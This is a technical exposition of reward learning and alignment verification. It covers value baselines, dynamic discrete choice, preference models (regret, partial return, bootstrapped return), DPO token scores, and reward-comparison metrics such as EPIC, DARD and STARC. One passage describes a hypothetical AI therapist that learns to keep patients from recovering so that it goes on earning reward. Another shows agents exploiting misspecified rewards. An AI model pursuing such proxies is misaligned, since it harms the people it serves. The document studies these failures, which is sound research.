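| Mean of the listed actions | 5.67 | −2.33 | −3.33 |
| Best action | 0 | −8 | −9 |

Left scores 8 more than right in every row, so the choice of baseline only affects how easy the numbers are to read and how errors spread. A reference action works well as a baseline if it means much the same thing in every state, like doing nothing or giving a plain refusal. But any error in the reference action's score affects every gap measured from it.

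The mean depends less on any one score, but it does depend on which actions are in the list. Adding a disastrous action with a score of −100 lowers the mean to −22.5, which makes turning right appear 23.5 better than average.

Subtracting the best action's score from every action's score shows how far each one falls short of the best. If the scores are noisy, the highest one is often inflated by the noise, so this baseline tends to be too high and to make the gaps look larger than they are. If the actions are sampled, the sample may also have missed a better one.

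van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treat the first two baselines as members of one family. They choose a reference policy and fix the average reward of its actions in each state. A policy that always takes one action gives the reference-action baseline, and a policy that chooses uniformly gives the mean.

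A baseline that is harmless for reading action values can change what an agent learns if someone subtracts it from the training rewards. Suppose we leave out "stop" again and use right as the reference action at J and the only move as the reference at G and D. Subtracting the reference action's reward in each state is a per-state offset. It removes the 10 at G and leaves rewards of −1 for left and 0 for everything else, so an agent trained on them would turn right.

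The method of van der Laan and colleagues avoids this by searching for a reward function that assigns zero to the reference actions and still explains the observed behaviour. At the junction, that function assigns 8 to left and 0 to everything else. If the average reward in each state has to be zero instead, the function assigns 4 to left, −4 to right and 0 afterwards. Both functions keep the value gap of 8 between left and right.

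### What economists found out about reference actions

Economists have studied this problem for decades as "dynamic discrete choice". They observe people or firms making repeated choices, assume that each choice maximises long-run payoff plus some random influence, and try to infer the payoffs. In a 1987 study by Rust, for example, the choice was whether to replace a bus's engine or keep running it as its mileage rose.

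Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that A actions and X states give A × X unknown payoffs, but the data supply only (A − 1) × X independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each state sum to one. This leaves one payoff per state undetermined, so analysts usually set the payoff of a reference action to zero. According to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), data cannot refute this assumption without further restrictions.

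Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences, and the present and future payoffs of the reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. With different assumptions, a different set fits equally well.

Even when the future payoffs of the reference action are unknown, the data determine the difference in value between two plans. For example, if the reference action is keeping an engine, one plan is to replace it now and keep the new one next time, and the other is to keep the current engine both times. Both plans assume optimal choices after that. In a one-step problem, this difference is the gap between the two actions' immediate payoffs. In a sequence, it also includes the first choice's effects on later payoffs, and Magnac and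 Thesmar show that the immediate payoff gap then cannot be recovered on its own.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a numerical example of how a convenient zero can cause trouble. A firm decides in each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10. An analyst who sees only the firm's choices and its operating profits has to assume one of these three numbers. Setting the scrap value to zero gives an estimated entry cost of −0.5, and setting the fixed cost to zero gives 113.5. All three versions predict the same choices in the original market. The table shows what they predict about entry when market conditions are poor:

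| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With 0.9 off the entry cost | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| With 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

A subsidy of a fixed amount has the same effect in all three versions, but the effect of a 10% subsidy differs because its size depends on the level of the entry cost, which the choices do not determine. In the second version the estimated cost is negative, so a 10% subsidy works as a tax and reduces entry.

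The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. An earlier model had assumed that the cost of leaving a field out of crops was zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land resale prices to estimate that cost and rejected the assumption. The model predicted the same long-run response to a change in crop returns with or without the assumption, but its predicted responses to a fertiliser tax differed in size and sometimes in direction.

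These results suggest that someone who infers a reward function from behaviour can use it to predict what happens if an action earns a bonus of 5, or if an action becomes unavailable and nothing else changes. The inferred function generally doesn't let them predict what happens if one action's reward is halved, or if the discount factor or the environment's dynamics change.

Value gaps in the original environment have stronger theoretical support. van der Laan and colleagues prove that, for an expert who chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value, the logarithm of those probabilities can serve as a reward function with the correct value gaps. At the junction, this expert turns right about once in 3,000 times. The logarithms of the two action probabilities are about −0.0003 and −8.0003, which differ by 8. The result again requires the same discount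 factor and the same dynamics.

### Choosing states to examine

In most states of a long task it hardly matters what the agent does next, so a random sample of states would mostly produce small gaps. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, includes critical states among the ways to summarise an agent's policy. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, take a definition from work by Huang and colleagues in 2018. A state is critical if

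Q(s, best action) − (the mean of Q over all actions) > t

where Q assumes optimal behaviour afterwards and t is a threshold that the user picks. In the two-action version of the junction, the left side is 9 − 5 = 4 at J and zero at G and D, where there is nothing to choose. A threshold of 3 would pick out J alone.

A suitable threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying them all by 100 raises the figure at J to 400 without changing any decision, so a threshold that suits one reward function may select every state or none with another. Sorting the states by their gap and reading from the top avoids this. The mean can also hide rare disasters. If 99 actions are equally good and one is worse by 50, the best action is only 0.5 above the mean. Also checking the gap between the best and worst actions would reveal the bad one.

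The learned reward may not produce large gaps in the states where it should. If a reward model gives G a value barely above D's, the gap at J will be small, and a reader looking for large gaps will skip the state where the model is most wrong. Brown and colleagues therefore choose critical states using the tester's reward function and then check what the agent does there. Without such a function, people can at least pick states where they know the choice matters.

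### Turning comparisons into a test

Brown and colleagues wanted to test whether an agent shares the tester's values by asking it a small number of questions. They call an agent aligned if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward function. They assume that the agent maximises its own reward function and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features.

The junction needs only one question. Let w₁ be the weight on taking the payment for turning right and w₂ the weight on taking the payment at G. From J, turning right collects one unit of the first feature, and turning left collects 0.9 units of the second after discounting. An agent with these weights strictly prefers left if

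0.9w₂ − w₁ > 0

The tester's weights of 1 and 10 give 8, which passes. Weights of 100 and 1,000 also pass, because scale doesn't matter. Weights of 1 and −10, which describe the junction with an offset of −20 at G, give −10 and fail. Weights of 10 and 11 fail by 0.1 because the reward at G, though larger, comes one step later. Weights of zero also fail, as they should, because an agent that gets no reward from either outcome might turn either way.

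For larger tasks, the test has one inequality for each state s, each best action a and each worse action b:

w′ · (F(s,a) − F(s,b)) > 0

Here w′ is the list of the agent's weights, and F(s,a) lists the discounted amount of each feature the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the tester's optimal policy. If all the inequalities hold, the tester's policy is also optimal for the agent's reward, because no single departure from it would increase the agent's expected return. Every action that the tester considers worse is also strictly worse for the agent, so every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the tester. The tester can compute the inequalities once, remove the redundant ones and use the rest on any agent with the same features, without working out each agent's optimal policy.

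In a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without entering the water, the test needed only two questions about preferences between routes. Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulation, where they built the test from a simulated person's answers about pairs of trajectories. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Real judges are less consistent than simulated ones, and their values may not fit a weighted sum of the chosen features.

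Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can only watch the agent act cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of observed actions. For instance, an agent that picks at random between a right and a wrong action passes a ten-question test about once in a thousand attempts. In their experiments on how to choose states for such a test, testing on critical states took far more questions than the other methods, because many of those states were important for the same reason. Choosing trajectories that would teach a learner the tester's reward gave nearly perfect accuracy with fewer questions.

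Comparing actions in one state can also reveal how rewards compare across states if the tester can build new environments. In another result by Brown and colleagues, each state offers a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Suppose a state's reward lies 60% of the way from the worst to the best. The agent should stay if the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and should gamble if the chance is 65%. Two environments, one where staying is slightly better in every state and one where gambling is, are enough to check the whole reward function to within a chosen tolerance. The tester needs to see the agent's full policy in both environments and fully control where actions lead, so the result is mainly theoretical.

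### Where comparisons go wrong

A comparison covers only the actions on the list, so a reader who left "stop" off it would miss the harm that a constant shift can do at the junction. The problem is worse with language models because nobody can list all possible responses. If a model gives a certain kind of response once in 1,000 times, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. Training can still make that response common if the reward model scores it highly. It helps to add samples from a model already trained on the reward and some deliberately odd responses, such as an empty answer or a single repeated phrase.

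Odd actions may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, in which case their scores depend on how the network extrapolates. Disagreement between separately trained models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker reassurance, because the models share data and usually a design, and can all make the same mistake. In a task with several steps, an ordinary-looking action may also lead to unfamiliar states. Its action value then includes rewards that no training data support, even if its immediate reward is reliable.

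Small gaps need caution even when the actions are familiar. When Brown and colleagues built tests with some tolerance for error, they kept only the questions whose estimated value gap was above a minimum. Large surveys of states can also produce many false positives. Comparing every pair among 10 actions in 100 states produces 4,500 gaps, and even if none of the differences were real, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 225 of them. Anyone who searches this widely should measure the interesting gaps again with new reward models and rollouts.

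## Whether the learned number is a reward or already a long-run value

Adding up later scores to get an action value makes sense only if each score is an immediate reward. Some learned reward functions give scores that already take the future into account, and then a gap between two actions means something different. The table shows the junction as it would look if a model had learned each of three quantities perfectly, with γ = 0.9 as before:

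| Quantity learned | Left at J | Right at J | Only move at G | Only move at D | Gap at J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| State value of the next state | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The optimal advantage is the advantage under an optimal policy, so it is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. A reader who mistook the second row for rewards would think that turning right gives an immediate reward of −8 and leaving G gives 0. The third row, read the same way, also shows no reward for leaving G, and the left turn looks like the source of the 10.

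### What people judge when they compare clips

What a model learns from comparisons depends partly on what people were judging when they made them. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the reward inside each clip, a sum known as the partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people judge each clip by its regret, the total amount by which its actions fall short of optimal ones. Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposed that people judge by the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the reward they expect after the clip ends.

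All three accounts put a score for each clip into the same logistic formula. Without discounting, the scores for a clip that runs from state s₀ to state s_T are:

| Account | Score of the clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | Σ A\*(s_t, a_t) |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) |

A\* is the optimal advantage, and V is the judge's own estimate of future reward.

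Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two clips start in the same square and last two steps, but the agent moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Both partial returns are −2, so the first account predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because each of the two wrong steps has a reward of −1 and takes another step to undo. With a gap of 4, about 98% of judgments should favour the clip where the agent approaches the goal. The bootstrapped return gives the same prediction.

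Those two accounts agree here because the state values in the middle of a clip cancel. If every action has a certain outcome,

Σ A\*(s_t, a_t) = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀)

where V\* is the state value under an optimal policy. The right side is the bootstrapped return of a judge with correct expectations, minus the value of the starting state. For two clips from the same state, that last term is the same and drops out. If the clips start in different places, the accounts can disagree. Suppose two agents end on the same square, but one walked there from two squares further out and the other from two squares nearer the goal. Their bootstrapped returns are equal, while their regrets are 0 and 4.

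The scores can also disagree because of luck. In the earlier example, the safe action gives 0 and the gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is slightly better on average, so someone who judges by regret would prefer a clip of a lost gamble to a clip of the safe action, while someone who judges by either of the other two scores would prefer the safe clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that instructions or the interface can influence which they use.

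One study tested partial return and regret on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned a delivery game. In the game, a van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for hitting a sheep. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, and the partial-return model gave them roughly 54%. Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them well. The game had no randomness, so the result does not show how people treat luck.

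### An advantage mistaken for a reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) examine what happens if people judge clips by regret while the training software assumes they judge by partial return. Under both accounts, a clip's score is the sum of some function g over its steps. Training adjusts g until the predicted choices match the data, but the code doesn't determine what g stands for. If people judge by regret, the fitted g approximates the optimal advantage, even if engineers call it a reward.

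With a perfect fit, this mistake does not harm training. The best action in every state scores 0 and no action scores more, so every state's optimal value is 0 and each action's value equals its immediate score. This is potential shaping with Φ = V\*. At the junction, with Φ(J) = 9 and Φ(G) = 10, the rewards 0, 1, 10 and 0 become 0, −8, 0 and 0. The gap between two actions' immediate scores is already the gap between their long-run values, so someone reading such a function learns nothing more from rollouts.

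A fitted advantage has errors, though, and the error in its overall level matters most. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine a constant added to every score. If the function is used as a reward in a task that can end early, that constant affects whether the agent finishes. Knox and colleagues studied this in random grid worlds, with simulated judges who followed the regret formula. They either trained an agent on the fitted function as a reward or had it take the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that the constant doesn't affect.

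Their remedy is to let clips run past the end of an episode by adding steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. Suppose one three-step clip reaches the end after its first step and another does not reach it. Adding c to the score of every real step raises the first total by c and the second by 3c, so comparing the clips now provides evidence about c. Including such clips greatly improved the agents trained on the function as a reward and made no noticeable difference to the other agents. It also moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way there.

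In 90 grid worlds, Knox and colleagues also tried subtracting the best score in each state from all the scores in that state, and the two methods then performed identically. They still advise against this fix because it is safe only if people judge by regret. If the fitted scores are true rewards, the subtraction can change which policy is best.

In the preprint of that paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined 1,080 runs and linked the remaining differences to loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If a loop has a positive total score, an agent that does not discount can circle it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when it should keep going. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of these fitted the prediction based on loops. All these experiments used simulated judges, so they show what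 happens if people judge by regret, but not how often people do so.

Knox and colleagues interpret chatbot training in the same way. Raters compare single responses, and developers train the chatbot to maximise each response's score as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting γ to 0. If the score is a reward, this is hard to justify for a system that holds long conversations. If the score is an optimal advantage, γ makes no difference, because the rater has already considered how the response will affect later turns.

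The code is the same whether the learned score is a reward or an advantage, but the gap between two responses' scores means different things. Suppose a reward model scores a clarifying question above an immediate answer. This could mean that raters like the question for its own sake, if the score is a reward, or that they expect it to lead to a better answer later, if the score is an advantage. Knox and colleagues argue that the advantage reading is more consistent, but they ran all their experiments in grid worlds.

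### Means scored as ends

A model can also learn state values and treat them as rewards, which can do more damage than learning an advantage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that this happens under five assumptions:

- People choose by bootstrapped return, using some value function V.
- The reward model scores states only, and the training software assumes partial return, including the state where each clip ends.
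- Every comparison is between two transitions from the same state.
- The comparisons link all the states, either directly or through a chain.
- The amount of data is unlimited.

The learned score then equals V plus a constant. To see why, take two transitions from s₀, one leading to s₁ and the other to s₁′. The probability that people prefer the first is

σ(r(s₀) + V(s₁) − r(s₀) − V(s₁′)) = σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′))

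and the model's prediction is σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)), where r̂ is the learned score. A perfect fit makes the differences in r̂ equal to the differences in V, and the chain of comparisons extends this to all states. Starting both transitions in the same state removes r(s₀) and leaves only the values, so even perfectly clean same-state data can teach a model the wrong quantity. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

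The paper shows the consequences in an environment with three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Stay, or try to reach the means, which works with probability ε |
| Means | −1 | Stay, or move on to the goal |
| Goal | M | Return to the common state |

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full round lasts 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. Relative to the common state, the means has a state value of 16.8 and the goal has 18.9. A model that has learned these values ranks the two actions at the means correctly, because moving on leads to a state worth 18.9 and staying leads to one worth 16.8.

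But an agent trained on these values as rewards will stay at the means, because staying earns it 16.8 per step while a full round averages 2.1. The true reward for staying is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Comparing action values computed from the immediate scores would reveal this problem, but comparing the scores themselves would not.

With these numbers, an agent trained on a blend of 87% true reward and only 13% value also stays at the means. The paper proves that for any fixed share of value, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the same failure.

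An advantage does not have this effect, because it subtracts the value of the state that the agent leaves, whereas using a state value as a reward subtracts nothing. Under the advantage, staying at the means gains no value, still loses 1, and gives up the 1.12 per step that a good policy earns, for a total of −2.12. The advantage of moving on is 0.

This does more harm in environments where the agent can easily revisit a useful state but cannot often revisit the goal. The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge is such a case, but the junction is not, because the agent passes through G only once.

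Another example in the paper is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward model trained on therapists' choices might reward the short abstentions themselves. The AI could then keep asking for short abstentions forever, since a cured patient would bring it no further reward.

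Marklund and Van Roy address this by fitting two functions, one for reward and one for the judge's expectations. They simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one, and so placed a high value on every corner. The method recovered the same reward function from both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also works if people judge by partial return, because the second function can then be zero. Real people may not follow the bootstrapped formula as closely as these simulated ones did.

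### Advantages learned from demonstrations

Reward functions learned from demonstrations can have the same problem. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to imitate an expert while a classifier tried to tell their actions apart. The classifier contains a learned function f and estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

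exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where π is the agent's policy. Once the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the best possible estimate is one half, which requires exp(f(s,a)) = π(a|s). So f becomes the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, that is the optimal advantage.

To separate reward from value, Fu and colleagues split the function into two parts:

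f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The proof that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and that h equals the optimal state value plus a constant, assumes a deterministic environment, a true reward that depends only on the state, and states linked in much the same way as in the theorem about means. That theorem also concerns models that score only states, but there the model recovers value instead of reward, because the standard method for learning from comparisons has no term like h to absorb the value.

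Fu and colleagues tested the idea on random tasks with 16 states and 4 actions. Every action in state 0 gave a reward of 1, and actions in all other states gave 0. A learned reward that depended only on the state recovered these rewards up to a constant, but one that depended on both state and action recovered a shaped advantage. They then replaced the transition probabilities and trained new agents on the learned rewards. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random.

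An advantage transfers badly, as the junction example shows. After the roadworks swap the two roads, right is the better turn, but the learned advantage is still 0 for left and −8 for right. An agent trained on it therefore keeps turning left and gets no reward.

Larger tests gave similar results. In a maze whose opening moved from one side to the other, only agents trained on the state-only reward from the new method reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on the state-action reward headed for the old route, which was now blocked. Fu and colleagues also shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot, which then had to walk. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for one copied from the intact robot.

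A reward function restricted to states cannot represent a reward for an action, such as the 1 for turning right at J. In one standard walking task where the environment did not change, the state-only version scored 892 and the state-action version scored 1,840.

### Token scores in a preference-tuned language model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The tuned model nevertheless implies a reward for each response, which apart from a per-prompt offset is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π is the tuned model, π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the drift penalty. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that if the tuned model is optimal,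 each term satisfies

β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

In this equation, s is the prompt plus the text so far, a is the next token, s′ is the text after adding it, and V\* accounts for the drift penalty. The right side is potential shaping with γ = 1 and Φ = V\*, so the log-ratio acts as an advantage for the token. If the reward arrives only with the last token, the log-ratio of any earlier token measures how much that token changes the expected outcome.

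Suppose β = 0.1, and tuning raises the probability of one token from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of another from 0.4 to 0.1. Their scores are 0.11 and −0.14, so their values differ by 0.25. A score can be positive here because V\*(s) is a kind of average over the starting model's choices, not the value of the best token.

Preference data alone cannot show that DPO's token scores are advantages rather than rewards. Two complete responses to the same prompt start in the same state, and nothing follows either of them. Summing token rewards or summing token advantages therefore gives the same gap between the responses. DPO produces advantages because of how it defines the score. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry model for tokens is equivalent to the regret model.

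In practice, token scores are less reliable than the equation suggests. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out that the labels apply only to whole responses, which makes the token-level optimum hard to reach. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of the token scores during training. The ranking of tokens moved closer to the final ranking over time, but the overlap between the top 20% of tokens and the final top 20% remained limited. The tokens identified as most important therefore depend on when in training they are scored.

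A positive score also doesn't mean that a token is correct. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), which uses log-ratios as a training signal for individual tokens, a positive value means only that the model is more confident in the token than the reference model is. The method uses the quality of the whole answer to determine whether to reward that confidence. *TokenRatio* (2026) uses advantages under the starting model instead of the optimal one, so comparing token scores from different methods requires checking which policy each score refers to.

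### Telling the cases apart

Four checks can help to identify what a function has learned. The table gives the results to expect from a perfect fit in a deterministic environment:

| Check | Immediate reward | Optimal advantage | State value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best score in each state | Usually varies | The same everywhere | Usually varies |
| Recompute the best actions with a different γ | They may change | They stay the same | They may change |
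| Change where actions lead and retrain the agent | It adapts | It repeats its old choices | It may seek states that are no longer useful |
| Predict human choices between clips with the same start and the same end | Accurate | Accurate | Often wrong |

The first two checks need no new data. In the junction example, the best true rewards in J, G and D are 1, 10 and 0, while the best advantages are all 0. Lowering γ below 0.1 makes turning right the better choice under the true rewards, but doesn't change which turn is better under the advantages. If a fitted function has learned advantages, its best scores will cluster around one number rather than match exactly, because the fit has errors. The first check does not work for language reward models trained on same-prompt comparisons, because those comparisons leave each prompt's offset free, so the best score for a prompt can be any number.

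Changing the dynamics is a stronger test, but the tester must be able to alter the environment. The change should make a different action best, as the roadworks do. Otherwise, all three kinds of function may pass the test.

For the last check, the tester asks people to choose between two routes of equal length that connect the same two states. People expect the same future after either route, so only the rewards along the way should affect their choice. A model that has learned state values will give a higher total to a route that spends longer in high-value states, even if those states give no reward. A learned advantage passes this check because both routes have the same starting and ending values, which cancel in the comparison. To detect an advantage, the tester can use clips that start in the same state and have the same total reward but end in different states. A true reward function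 scores these clips equally, but an advantage gives a higher total to the clip with the better ending.

In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, the reward estimates also improved faster when every training clip ended in the same state, especially when the simulated person's expectations strongly influenced their choices.

Pairs of actions that lead to the same state are hard to find in conversations, because the state includes all the text so far and two different conversations never reach the same state until they end. A tester can instead change the apparent dynamics, for example by adding to the prompt that the user will read only one reply. A clarifying question then can't lead to a better answer. If the reward model still scores the question well above a direct answer, the model probably rewards questions for their own sake.

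## Standard forms for comparing whole reward functions

Checking actions one state at a time is slow in a task with thousands of states, and it doesn't produce a single measure of how much two reward functions differ. Both problems become easier after converting each reward function to a canonical form, a standard version shared by all functions that differ only by potential shaping. The three main formulas for this are EPIC, DARD and value-adjusted levelling, which all build on subtracting a baseline within each state.

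### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). They believe it was the first method to evaluate reward functions quantitatively without training a policy. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a randomly drawn action and a randomly drawn next state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical form is

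C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

The table shows what happens to each term if someone shapes the reward with a potential Φ, whose average over states is Φ̄:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s,a,s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γm(s′) | −γΦ(s′) + γ²Φ̄ |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γM | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero. The second term cancels the potential of the next state, the third cancels the potential of the current state, and the last removes the leftover averages. A constant added to every reward also cancels.

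Subtracting m(s) is the mean baseline applied to immediate rewards. Used alone, it would erase the 10 at G, just as subtracting a reference action's reward does. The term γm(s′) makes up for this by adding 0.9 × 10 to the reward for the move that leads to G.

The next state in these averages is drawn without regard to whether the action can lead there. The junction has four places, counting the end of the episode, which makes 16 ordered pairs, but only four of these pairs are moves that can happen. Gleave and colleagues chose to include the others because a move that is impossible during training may become possible later. But a learned reward model has no data about such moves. Suppose a model is right about the four real moves but scores a jump from G back to J 40 points too low. Averaged over four places, the error lowers m(G) by 10, and the gap between left and right in the canonical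 form falls from 8 to −1.

### DARD

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No reward model has seen this happen, so its score for it is likely to be arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw more realistic next states:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

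Here E is an average over random actions A, which can lead from s to a state S′ and from s′ to a state S″. As in EPIC, the second term cancels the potential of s′ and the third cancels the potential of s. These two terms leave the average potentials of S″ and S′, which the last term removes.

The last term still includes some impossible moves, because it pairs S′ with a state reached from s′. Wulfe and colleagues argue that these moves are close to realistic ones. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic problem in *STARC*. The last term depends on s and s′ jointly, but a potential is a function of a single state, so DARD's canonical form is generally not a shaped version of the original reward. It is unclear whether the canonical form even ranks policies in the same order as the original.

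### Value-adjusted levelling

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. One canonical form for it is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It requires a fixed policy π, which can be any policy, and the state values V of that policy under the reward in question:

C(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

The average is over the states S′ that action a actually leads to. Shaping adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers each state's value by that state's potential. The change in γV(S′) therefore cancels γΦ(S′), and the change in −V(s) cancels −Φ(s). Averaging over S′ also removes the effect of moving reward between successor states, so all the sets of rewards for the icy bridge that average 8 have the same canonical form. EPIC and DARD do not remove the differences between these sets.

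The average in the formula is the action value of a under π, so

C(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

Value-adjusted levelling therefore gives the advantage of each action under the chosen policy.

With a policy that turns left or right equally often, the original rewards give V(J) = 5, V(G) = 10 and V(D) = 0. The canonical form is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 for left and 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 for right. With the shaped rewards all three state values are 0, so the canonical form equals the rewards themselves, which are also 4 and −4. The table compares the three formulas:

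| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | EPIC | DARD | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at J | 0 | 4 | 6.14 | 4 | 4 |
| Right at J | 1 | −4 | −1.86 | −4 | −4 |
| Only move at G | 10 | 0 | −2.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Only move at D | 0 | 0 | −2.36 | 0 | 0 |

The EPIC column averages evenly over the four places and assumes that the shaping formula also holds for impossible moves. All three formulas give a gap of 8 at J, but only because the episode ends after two steps. EPIC and DARD account for rewards only one step past the current move. If G led to an empty corridor and the 10 came one step later, both would put right ahead of left by 1, while VAL would still put left ahead, by 7.1. An optimal agent using EPIC's canonical form would still turn left, but a reader would have to work out the action values to see why, whereas VAL's gaps are already differences in long-run value.

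The numbers VAL gives depend on the policy. With an optimal policy, they are 0 for left and −8 for right. Anyone comparing two reward functions has to use the same policy for both.

### From a canonical form to a distance

EPIC and DARD measure how strongly two canonical forms correlate over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. If ρ is the correlation, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

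The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so multiplying one function by 100 doesn't change the distance. Over the four possible moves at the junction, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of −0.08 and a distance of 0.74, close to the value for uncorrelated rewards. Their canonical forms have a distance of 0.

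A STARC distance divides each canonical form by its overall size and then measures how far apart the results are. Both the size and the distance can be Euclidean, which gives a result between 0 and 2. In the version of the junction with "stop" as a third action, left, right and stop have advantages of 5.67, −2.33 and −3.33 under a policy that picks each action with equal probability. A second reward function that swaps the values of right and stop is at a distance of 0.20, because both functions rate left far above the other actions. A function that swaps left and right is at a distance of 1.62.

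### What the distances guarantee

Suppose R₁ is the true reward and R₂ a learned one, and an agent moves from one policy to another that R₂ rates at least as highly. The regret is the return this costs the agent according to R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every STARC distance d,

regret ≤ U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × d

where the returns are those under R₁, and U depends on the environment but not on the two reward functions. They also prove a lower bound. For any two reward functions, some such change of policy costs at least L times the same product, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

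The upper bound starts from the fact that if two reward functions never differ by more than δ on any transition, no policy's return differs by more than δ / (1 − γ) between them. This fact also appears in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a policy has a higher return than another under one function, its return can therefore be lower under the second function by at most 2δ / (1 − γ), which is 20δ when γ = 0.9.

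Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound for EPIC that covers agents with optimal policies:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of R₁) × D / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often the agents visit any transition than the coverage distribution does. With K = 10 and γ = 0.99, an EPIC distance of 0.01 allows a regret of up to 160 times the size of the reward. An agent that earned a reward of that size at every step forever would collect a discounted total of only 100 times that size, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. However, the EPIC bound holds under any dynamics, while a STARC distance applies only to the environment used to calculate it.

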